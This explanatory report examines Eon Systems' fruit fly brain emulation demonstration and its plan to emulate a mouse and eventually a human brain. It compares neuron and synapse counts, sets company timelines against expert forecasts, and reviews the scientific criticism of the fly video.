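# Eon Systems' plan to scale from a fruit fly brain emulation to human mind uploading

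## Eon Systems, brain emulation, and the three brains compared

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that builds computer models of brains. In March 2026, it showed a model of a fruit fly's brain steering a simulated body. It plans to model a mouse brain next, then attempt a human brain. Its long-term goal is to transfer human minds to computers.

Accounts from the week of the announcement agree on that order. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives it as fly, mouse, human. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) summarises a 9 March interview with Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, while the company was raising money for the mouse emulation. It gives "mind migration" to the cloud as the eventual aim. Eon Systems describes its mission more soberly on its website, as "emulating human-scale intelligence".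 A company could do that without transferring any particular person's mind, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish the two goals.

### Who runs Eon, and with what money

Chief executive Michael Andregg founded Eon in 2024, according to *Michael Andregg*, his entry in the business directory The Org. He had previously founded Halcyon Molecular, which tried to sequence DNA with electron microscopes, and co-founded Fathom Radiant, which develops hardware for training neural networks at roughly the scale of a human brain. The venture fund Untapped Ventures names Aurelia Song as chief scientific officer in the notice of its investment. She also leads Nectome, a company that studies how brains physically form memories. Eon's technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) credits the virtual fly to Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares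 and Philip Shiu. Shiu had earlier led the work on the brain model at the centre of the demonstration.

The post calls Wissner-Gross "co-founder and founding advisor", and the website lists him among the company's advisers, alongside the geneticist George Church and the economist Robin Hanson. He was the first to share the fly on X. Much of what the public heard about Eon that month therefore came from an adviser and is not necessarily a commitment by the chief executive.

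The company's full name is Eon Systems PBC, for public benefit corporation. In American law, this is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose, which its directors must weigh along with shareholders' returns. This status does not require the company to publish its science or let outsiders check it, so it has little bearing on whether the plan will work.

Eon Systems' early funding on record is small. Untapped Ventures describes a seed round (a start-up's first substantial investment) of $3.5 million, led by Protocol Labs, a technology company known for decentralised file storage. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars, but says this figure could easily be out by a factor of ten. An unrelated company named Eon, which lets businesses reverse damage from AI agents, raised $250 million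 in December 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Eon raises $250m at $7bn to let companies rewind AI agents’ damage*).

The investor's notice also refers to a completed map of the mouse brain, but no such map exists. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

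That 2025 report is the fullest survey of the field, but it is not fully independent of Eon. Shiu is one of its five authors, and the acknowledgements thank Andregg. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so some overlap is hard to avoid. They also openly acknowledge what nobody can yet do.

### Simulation, emulation, upload

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. A single neuron can have thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but it does not directly show how strongly one neuron drives another in the living animal. This is a large part of why a finished connectome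 is not yet a working model.

Even specialists use the remaining terms inconsistently. Schons, who led the 2025 report, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large language models are in a sense brain simulators. But in his own essay he writes that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) distinguished simulation from emulation in a way that Zanichelli and colleagues still use. A simulation reproduces some features of a system, with simplifications, and may get the outward behaviour right by any means. An emulation gets the behaviour right by reproducing the system's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions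 very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Let *x(t)* be the state of a brain at time *t*, and *I* the input from its senses. The brain moves to its next state by some rule *f*, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and produces an output *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. If the model starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, all within some tolerance, it simulates the brain. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The diary model may match *O* closely even if its *F* is unrelated to *f*.

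Applied strictly, this standard would probably make brain emulation impossible. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. Nobody could then distinguish the model's activity from activity the real brain might have produced.

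An upload is an emulation that supposedly carries over a particular individual, with that individual's memories and dispositions. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a person emulation and note that "uploading" is also used informally for brain emulation in general. The headline on Wissner-Gross's interview used the word loosely. In the narrower senses, the fly is not an upload. It is also hard to call it a full emulation, because Eon's own post says that learning, hormonal changes and plasticity (change in synapses with experience) are largely missing from the model. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote "We have not uploaded flies" in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), which reviews a later group of virtual flies.

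### The 2008 roadmap

Eon's plan has a clear precursor in the brain emulation roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008. The roadmap was based on a two-day workshop on what emulation would take, held in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom described emulation as a theoretical technology and the roadmap as a first draft. Sandberg is now one of Eon's advisers.

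The roadmap's most important hypothesis is that people can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they have a database of its parts (the shapes of the neurons; the locations, sizes and types of the synapses) and know the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If this is right, going from fly to mouse to human mostly means doing the same work on more tissue, and a staged plan like Eon's makes sense.

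It may not be right. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from the McGovern Institute, MIT's centre for brain research, describes a more demanding task, in which researchers would have to map all of the brain's circuits and also understand what each one does. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the institute, points to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Scientists know its wiring well but have not managed to emulate its brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. Sandberg and Bostrom could accept that, since they asked for the local rules as well as the parts. But the worm example suggests that the rules are harder to work out than the parts, and a bigger map would not supply them.

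### Three brains in numbers

Neuron counts and brain volumes are fairly well settled. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) lists 139,255 neurons for the fly, which other sources round to 140,000.

Synapse counts are much rougher. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole mouse brain, so the mouse figure in the table is extrapolated from the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, where software detected 523 million synapses. Multiplying by the volume of the brain gives 220 to 240 billion. This assumes the same synapse density throughout the brain, which is doubtful because about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with quite different circuitry. For humans, the McGovern Institute gives more than 100 trillion synapses, while the essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives 170 trillion.

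| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,255, from Nexithon Technologies | 70 million, from Schons; 63–70 million, from Zanichelli and colleagues | 86 billion, from Schons |
| Synapses | Over 50 million, from Zanichelli and colleagues | Roughly 220–240 billion, extrapolated from Zanichelli and colleagues | Over 100 trillion, from the McGovern Institute; 170 trillion, from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |
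| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³, from Zanichelli and colleagues | 420–460 mm³, from Zanichelli and colleagues | 1,200 cm³, or 1.2 million mm³, from Zanichelli and colleagues |

The fly brain has about 139,000 neurons, the mouse brain 70 million, and the human brain 86 billion. The mouse has roughly 500 times as many neurons as the fly. The human has roughly 620,000 times as many as the fly and about 1,200 times as many as the mouse.

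Eon's announcement used a different multiple. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, reported the mouse brain as around 560 times the size of the fly's, which is 70 million divided by 125,000. The Decoder's report uses the same base, "over 125,000 neurons". The 125,000 figure very likely comes from Shiu's 2024 model, which used a little over 127,400 proofread neurons (proofreading corrects errors in the software's tracing). The larger figure of 139,255 covers the whole brain. Eon's technical post gives approximately 140,000, so the company has used both counts.

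A third count appeared in September 2026, when researchers released a map of a male fly with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. This count includes about 33,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. All three counts are correct, and the choice between them hardly matters for judging the plan. Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, and 127,400 out of 139,255 is about 91 per cent.

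The choice between counting neurons and counting synapses matters much more. From fly to mouse, neurons increase about 500 times and synapses about 4,400 to 4,800 times. From fly to human, neurons increase 620,000 times and synapses between 2 million and 3.4 million times. Synapses increase more because each mammalian neuron has more connections. The fly averages about 360 synapses per neuron, the mouse a little over 3,000, and the human between 1,200 and 2,000. The mouse's higher average than the human's is odd and is a reason for caution about the inputs, which are a single sample of cortex for one and round totals for the other. But even if the mouse estimate were five times too high, synapses would still increase nearly 900 times from fly to mouse, compared with 500 times for neurons.

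Volume grows faster than either, because neurons are packed far more loosely in mammal brains. A mouse brain is more than 10,000 times as large as a fly's, and a human brain about 30 million times. The fly brain has about 3.5 million neurons per cubic millimetre. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has about 120,000, and a similar sample of human cortex has about 16,000. Microscopes have to cover volume and a computer has to keep track of synapses, so "500 times" or "560 times" understates how much both imaging and computing must grow in the first step of the plan.

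### The steps of the work

The fly demonstration could start in the middle. Eon used a published connectome, and the McGovern Institute notes that mapping the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists, along with AI tools and proofreaders around the world, six years. A mouse emulation has no such map to start from. Sandberg and Bostrom's chapters run from scanning a brain to validating the model, and Zanichelli and colleagues put one more stage in front, recording from living animals. In order, the work goes like this:

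1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in living animals, both to set the model's parameters and to have something to check it against.
2. After death they preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place.
3. They slice the tissue or swell it in a gel, and image it finely enough to see single synapses, which destroys the brain in the process.
4. Software divides the images into separate cells and finds the synapses between them.
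5. Human proofreaders, with growing help from AI, correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one.
6. Modellers work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, from recordings where they have them and from anatomy and molecular labels where they do not.
7. Engineers run the model on computers with enough memory and fast enough connections, and link it to a simulated body and surroundings.
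8. Researchers test the result against the activity and behaviour of real animals, including in situations that they did not use to build it.

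## What Eon and Alex Wissner-Gross have said about dates, and what outside experts expect

Eon has publicly set one dated target: to emulate a mouse within two years. Depending on when those two years began, the deadline falls between mid-2027 and spring 2028. The company does not appear to have committed to a date for emulating a human. The most detailed outside forecast puts a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, with very wide margins of error for both.

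### The mouse target of 2025

The target dates back to at least the summer of 2025. Eon Systems' *Microscopy Specialist/Technician/Engineer* (2025), a job advertisement, was posted on 27 August on the jobs board of Protocol Labs, which led Eon's seed round. It described the company's mission as developing brain emulation technology "to empower humanity over the next decade", beginning with "a fully emulated digital twin of a mouse within the next two years". The same sentence appears in Eon Systems' *Expansion Microscopy Scientist* (2025), an advertisement dated 3 September.

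Counting two years from those dates puts the mouse at about September 2027, but the real starting point may be a little earlier. The August advertisement had an application deadline of 11 July 2025, more than six weeks before it was posted, so Eon had probably written the text by early summer. In that case the two years would end around July 2027.

The wording is ambitious about scope as well as time. Taken literally, Eon was promising to model a mouse's body as well as its brain, and perhaps to copy an individual animal, since a digital twin usually means a model of one particular thing. The advertisements set no test that the twin would have to pass. The goal for the decade is even vaguer. The decade would end in 2035, but "empower humanity" could describe many things short of a human emulation, so 2035 shouldn't be treated as Eon's date for uploading people.

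Two years before its deadline, Eon was still recruiting people to work out how to prepare brain tissue for imaging. It wanted the September recruit to work on expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel so that a light microscope can resolve fine detail. The tasks included developing ways to stain brain tissue more than a millimetre thick and processing entire mammalian brains in sections.

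### What the founders said in March 2026

The fly announcement brought Eon far more attention than the advertisements had, but the founders' statements that week contained few dates. Wissner-Gross wrote about the fly in his newsletter, The Innermost Loop. In the passage that Human Progress reprinted, he explained how the demonstration worked and gave no date for anything that might follow. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, an X thread of 8 March that Eon also keeps on its website, Andregg (2026) called the fly "just the beginning" and named uploading as one of three uses for emulation. He gave no year for a human upload and did not mention a mouse.

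Wissner-Gross came closest to giving a date for human mind uploading the next day, in an interview on the live technology show TBPN. According to the transcript, he was "not sure of the precise timetable", but thought that in five or ten years the world would see "marked progress" on brain emulation and on transferring human intelligence to substrates other than the biological brain. TBPN Digest's machine-made summary overstates this, reporting him as saying that "mind migration to the cloud" is 5 to 10 years away.

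Five to ten years from the interview is March 2031 to March 2036. But he forecast marked progress, which is a much weaker claim than finished uploading. A good mouse emulation in 2034 would arguably satisfy the forecast, even if another group produced it, since he was talking about the world and not about Eon. Earlier in the interview he said the field was "many orders of magnitude" away from a human brain and that human emulation would not happen immediately. He compared the fly to the lowest levels on the scale engineers use for driverless cars.

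When the hosts asked whether Eon would do more flies or go straight to a mouse, he answered that it wanted to tackle "both mice and men". He said the timing would depend on technical progress and on fundraising, which the company was just beginning. He did not repeat the two-year target. His estimate of five to ten years is best read as an adviser's personal forecast for the field, and the mouse target as the company's own.

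### The press reports and afterwards

The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and had a long-term goal, with no date, of emulating a human brain. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) also reported the two-year goal, and called it ambitious "to put it generously". In April, Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* said the company predicted a simulation of the entire mouse connectome within the next two years. Startbase's 11 March report, *Neuroscience & AI*, instead placed both the mouse and the human brain "in the long term".

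Counting two years from these reports puts the deadline in March or April 2028, but it is unclear whether Eon itself moved it. None of the three reports that give the two-year figure attributes it to a named person at the company, so the reporters may have repeated the wording from 2025. If Eon did renew the promise in March 2026, its estimate for the mouse was still two years, even though more than six months had passed.

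Accounts also differ on what Eon has promised. The 2025 advertisements describe a digital twin of a mouse, The Decoder describes an emulation of its brain, and Wright describes a simulation of its connectome. The simulation would be by far the easiest to declare finished, because it could mean applying the fly's simple neuron model to a bigger wiring diagram. Andregg has also kept the definition of uploading loose. When The Verge asked him about outside criticism of the fly, he said that uploading comes in "different levels" and that much more work remained to reach "the level of upload that we may want for ourselves someday".

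An undated Eon Systems advertisement for a laboratory lead, online by May 2026, described the company's mission as helping to "bring human intelligence into the digital age". It gave no dates for this, and the earlier references to two years and a decade were gone. The company may have dropped the target, or somebody may only have rewritten the introduction. The example projects still included developing protocols for staining tissue more than a millimetre thick, as they had the previous September. This gives no sign that the laboratory had moved on to later steps, but it is weak evidence because companies reuse advertisement text.

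Eon does not appear to have announced a mouse result or any new funding since April 2026. When Nexithon Technologies wrote about the company on 6 December 2026, it still described the fly demonstration from March. Eon could have unpublished results, but by that December about nine months remained before the earlier deadline and fifteen before the later one.

Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, an undated draft of a home page hosted outside the company's own domain, also includes a schedule for human uploads. It prices them at $7 million each in "Year 2" and $100,000 in "Year 6", but does not give the starting year, so these cannot be converted to calendar dates. The draft also describes Eon as treating the work as "an engineering sprint instead of a decades-long research program". Eon may never have adopted any of this, and the draft is not evidence of the company's current plans.

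| Date | Source | What it covers | Time given | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Eon Systems, job advertisements | "Digital twin" of a mouse | Two years | August–September 2027 |
| August–September 2025 | Eon Systems, job advertisements | Brain emulation technology | A decade | 2035 |
| 8 March 2026 | Andregg, thread on X | Uploading | None | None |
| 9 March 2026 | Wissner-Gross on TBPN | "Marked progress" on emulation and on transferring human minds | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
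| March 2026 | The Decoder | Emulation of a mouse brain | Two years | March 2028 |
| March 2026 | The Decoder | Simulation of a human brain | "Long-term" | None |
| April 2026 | Wright | Simulation of a mouse connectome | Two years | April 2028 |
| Online by May 2026 | Eon Systems, job advertisement | Human intelligence in "the digital age" | None | None |

### What outside experts expect

Schons has given the most detailed outside forecast. In 2026, he estimated that researchers could build an accurate and well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a zebrafish larva's, in three to eight years, or roughly 2029 to 2034. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s and of a human brain by the late 2040s.

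Schons calls these dates optimistic. His margins allow ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which would push the mouse into the 2040s and the human to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The dates are rough, and Schons says he based the fly figure on conversations with experts and guesses from technological trends. Still, Eon's deadline for a mouse emulation falls before the earliest date he expects a good fly emulation.

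His main reason is a shortage of data. Modellers need to know how each neuron behaves, and the most direct way to find out is to record all of them while they are active. Nobody has done this for the whole brain of any adult animal. The most complete recording, according to Schons, covers about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* for a few minutes. He does not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the near term. Anyone modelling a mouse brain would therefore have to infer much of its neurons' behaviour from anatomy and molecules, an approach he considers promising but speculative.

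The two-year target faces a problem at an even earlier step, mapping the brain's wiring. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping the mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Wright points out that researchers took nine years to map what he calls the visual system of a mouse, though they actually mapped only one cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

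Some of these comparisons are unfair to Eon, because the methods have improved so much. Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, molecular labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software could cut the time for a full mouse map to about five years, at a small fraction of Wellcome's estimated cost. But five years from 2026 is 2031, and even counting from Eon's founding in 2024 gives 2029. On this fairly hopeful estimate, the map alone would take longer than Eon has allowed for the map, the model and the tests together.

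The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that a human emulation was "likely a few decades away", and gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. The institute was describing the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, which Schons led and the institute's own Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so its report is closer to a repeat of their forecast than to independent support for it. The dates for the mouse and the human come from an essay that Schons wrote alone, so they can't be attributed to his co-author Shiu, of Eon.

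*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, relying heavily on the same work. It cautions that forecasters usually mean running a human brain for a few seconds with fixed synapses, so the model could not learn or form new memories. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals. Uploading a particular person would come later than his late-2040s estimate, but he does not say how much later.

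This difference may also explain an apparent disagreement about the fly. According to a March 2026 essay read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), much of the fly neuroscience community had thought uploading a fly was likely decades away. Schons's estimate of three to eight years is for an accurate emulation, which need not preserve any individual fly's memories. The experts he spoke to, many of whom work on emulation, may also be more hopeful than fly researchers in general.

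Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, doubts that any date is right. He told Wright that the human connectome is too complex for a computer ever to simulate fully, because experience keeps reshaping the connections. This is a good objection to a model that freezes the wiring at the moment of death, but a weaker one to a model that includes rules for how synapses change, since its connections could change too. Nobody yet knows those rules well enough to build such a model, so for now Friston's point supports the later dates more than it supports the view that emulation will never happen.

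Going by the transcript of Wissner-Gross's interview, he and Schons hardly disagree about when a human brain could be emulated. There could be marked progress by 2036 and a first human emulation in the late 2040s. Eon and the outside forecasters differ mainly on when a mouse brain will be emulated.

### How much time faster AI could save

Human emulation could arrive sooner than these forecasts if AI does much of the research. The mid-2040s figure in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If somebody does, the essay estimates that human emulation could follow several years later, but probably not several months later, with a minimum of about one year.

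Tracing neurons and correcting tracing errors would speed up most, because both are done entirely on computers. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Untapped Ventures, an investor in Eon, argued that AI could do all the proofreading and cut its cost a thousandfold. According to the essay, both tasks would become essentially free with AGI.

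AI could also design better experiments and might replace some of them. Modellers need to know how neurons change in response to the signals they receive. They can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure the result, or they can simulate the molecules inside a synapse. The simulation currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as the experiment. According to the essay, AI could lower that cost, but researchers would probably still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the answers.

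The physical steps are harder to speed up. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. Fixing, swelling and staining a brain takes several weeks, no matter how many robots do the work. Imaging can go faster with more equipment, but finishing in a month instead of a year takes twelve times as many microscopes. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that failed to label an important molecule cannot go back and label it. According to the essay, researchers will therefore probably scan, emulate and test at least one whole mouse before they attempt a human, with each failed attempt adding weeks or months.

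It gives the following times for a world with superintelligent AI:

- 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons compute and change
- 2 to 4 months to scan a mouse, build the emulation and check it against the animal's behaviour
- 2 to 4 months to scan and reconstruct a human brain

Most of these steps have to happen in order, so the total is somewhere between 7 and 20 months. The essay estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. At the same rate, the last step, a scan of two to four months, would take between 48,000 and 96,000. The microscopes are simple enough to mass-produce, according to the essay, but nobody has built anywhere near that many.

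Schons is more doubtful about AI in general. He expects it to help enormously in some places, but does not think the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps that can each fail. Much of the skill involved takes years of lab practice. New findings could also add work, for example if modellers needed hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron instead of a few. The 7 to 20 months leave little room for such surprises, and the true figure would probably be higher.

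Even so, a reader who expects very capable AI within a few years has some reason to take 2031 to 2036 seriously for human uploading. Wissner-Gross seems to be one. He told TBPN that AGI had arrived in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and that AI was now improving itself.

Better AI helps much less with the two-year mouse target. It could do the tracing, but Eon would first have to stain, swell and image a whole mouse brain, work it was advertising jobs for. If a stain fails to reach the middle of a thick piece of tissue, somebody has to prepare another piece and try again. Money could buy more staff and microscopes, and according to the essay, spending on the scale of the AI industry's would make emulation arrive sooner. Eon's seed round, its only publicly recorded funding, is about a third of one per cent of what Schons expects the first mouse to cost.

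## The fruit fly demonstration as a starting point

Eon's demonstration is a short video of a simulated fly in a sandy arena. The fly walks towards some slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Flickering dots beside it, arranged in the shape of a fly's brain, represent neural activity. A model of the brain picked each action from a short list, and separate software that could already make the simulated body walk and groom carried it out. The video is therefore weak evidence that Eon has emulated a fly. The brain model is a more serious achievement, but most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on live flies published in 2024, before the model was connected to a simulated body.

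### How the loop works

Eon Systems describes the system as a loop with four stages:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as the fly's leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and activity spreads from those neurons through the connectome.
3. The software reads how fast a few chosen neurons are firing and converts this into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "groom".
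4. Controllers in the virtual body turn the commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of the neurons that Eon reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from an insect's brain to the circuits that move its body. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon uses a handful. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and aDN1 triggers grooming of the antennae. Eon compares them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict much of what the car will do without modelling its engine. When oDN1 fires, the body's controllers, not the brain model, determine where each of the six legs goes.

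The connectome accounts for more of the behavior in feeding. When a virtual leg or the mouthpart touches sugar, Eon's software makes sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model fire. They excite other neurons, and after several steps the signal reaches MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. The software reads MN9's firing, and the body starts to feed. Because MN9 lies within the mapped brain, the model can carry the signal from taste neuron to motor neuron without the missing nerve cord.

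Very little of the simulated brain is active. In the 2024 version of the model, 45 of the 127,400 neurons respond when the sugar neurons fire 10 times a second, and 455 respond when they fire 200 times a second. The rest stay silent because neurons in the model fire only when something drives them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active.

### What Eon borrowed and what it added

Eon calls the system an integration effort, and academic researchers made nearly all of its parts. The wiring comes from FlyWire, the consortium that published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain in 2024.

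In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned that wiring into a working model of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which sum their inputs, lose charge over time and fire at a threshold. Each neuron's voltage *v* follows the rule *dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T*, where *v₀* is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades within several milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* rises or falls by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

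Every neuron has the same settings. A neuron's neurotransmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses, determines whether it excites or inhibits others. Other researchers' software had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum. The feeding response in Eon's video therefore results partly from this adjustment, but it also depends on the wiring. At that sugar rate, MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connections, but in 1 simulation out of 100 when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random.

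Vision comes from a separate model by Lappalainen and colleagues, also from 2024. It is an artificial network with the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron, trained to detect motion. To get it to work, the researchers limited it to a single task and a simple kind of synapse, according to Machine Learning for Science (2024). Eon feeds this model's activity into the brain model but calls the result somewhat "decorative", because it barely affects what the fly does. The glowing neurons that fill half the screen in the video show the visual model, according to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, so viewers were mostly watching activity that was not controlling the fly.

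The body is NeuroMechFly v2, which Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024) built at the Swiss university EPFL to study how the brain and the motor system work together. It has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon slightly modified the model's walking controllers, which imitate the gait of real flies.

Eon's contribution was to connect these parts. It had to decide how strongly each event should activate the sensory neurons, which neurons to read, and how sharply the fly should turn for a given firing rate. Eon says it chose these mappings by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. This is a weakness because Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They rely only on broad differences between conditions, but Eon had to convert the rates themselves into speeds.

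Outsiders cannot easily check those choices. The Decoder reported that Eon put code for the brain model on GitHub, but a hobbyist who tried to repeat the demonstration that month found no code connecting the brain to the body. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, he describes joining the released brain code to NeuroMechFly in about three days and getting a fly that shuffled forwards. The motion came from a neuron called P9, which the released experiments stimulate directly, and not from the taste of sugar, as he had hoped. Eon's final version may work differently, since the company names oDN1 as its control for speed.

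### What the 91 and 95 per cent figures count

Andregg wrote in his thread that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy". He credited the graph of connections, the number of synapses in each connection, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The 2024 model has the same four components, and the figure almost certainly comes from tests of that model. Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were right.

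Most of those predictions concerned a single movement, the lifting of the proboscis. The researchers took 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region and used the model to predict whether activating each type would make MN9 fire. For each type, they then bred flies in which light could activate those neurons, fixed the flies to glass slides, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted would lift the proboscis and 91 of the 95 it predicted would not.

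That makes 101 right out of 106, or 95 per cent, which is probably the source of the other figure in circulation. Wissner-Gross's post about the fly, quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, said the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy.

Both percentages make the model look better than it is, because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis. A model that predicted "no movement" every time would have got 92 of the 106 right, or 87 per cent. The 14 types that did move the proboscis are a more informative test. The model identified 10 of them and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type, which is far better than guessing and impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Shiu and colleagues also report 84 per cent accuracy without this experiment, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions.

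Some of the model's correct predictions were also surprising. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and live flies behaved that way. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this.

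Neither percentage measures the behaviour of the fly in the video. Shiu and colleagues tested whether a particular stimulus switches on a neuron or a muscle, not whether a fly walks at a realistic speed, grooms for a realistic time, or stops in the right place. Measuring that would require comparing the virtual fly's movements with recordings of real flies, and Eon does not appear to have published such a comparison.

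### The dispute over the video

The main objection concerns the body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a March 2026 essay, says a simple script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, but Eon's fly has none of these neurons. The essay also points out that NeuroMechFly's makers had already published a remarkably similar video of their fly navigating by its senses, without using a connectome.

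Carboncopies Foundation goes further. It argues that the body's controllers smooth over the brain model's mistakes, so even random signals could be made to look like a fly's behaviour, which it calls a "puppet effect". It also thinks the arena may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible action at each moment, in which case nobody can tell whether the brain model is deciding anything.

The point about random signals is too strong for feeding. MN9 almost never fired in shuffled versions of the 2024 model, so a fly with a scrambled brain would probably not have eaten when it reached the banana. The point about the script still holds, because a script would do as well as the connectome in this arena. The fly's success there therefore cannot show that the connectome works.

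These critics are not hostile to brain emulation. Carboncopies had invited Shiu to a workshop on validating emulations the year before. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School who co-authored the 2024 model, told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*) that Eon had "under-delivered" and that its claim of a "real uploaded animal" was not credible. He wanted a full specification of the method and a comparison with real flies on clearly defined measures. He also noted that Eon had not explained the 91 per cent figure and that the simulated fly does not fly.

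Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's whole brain, because it had the connections but not the neurotransmitters or synapse strengths. This is slightly unfair, since the model includes a predicted transmitter for each neuron and uses the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength. But nobody measured those strengths, and Nayebi is right that the model also lacks a real motor system.

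Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, was the harshest critic. In a statement on X, he called the video misleading and accused Eon of claiming a victory that will belong to the fly researchers who eventually earn it. He thinks the biggest missing piece is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which could take many years or decades to complete. He also worries that investors and the public will now think the field is much further along than it is.

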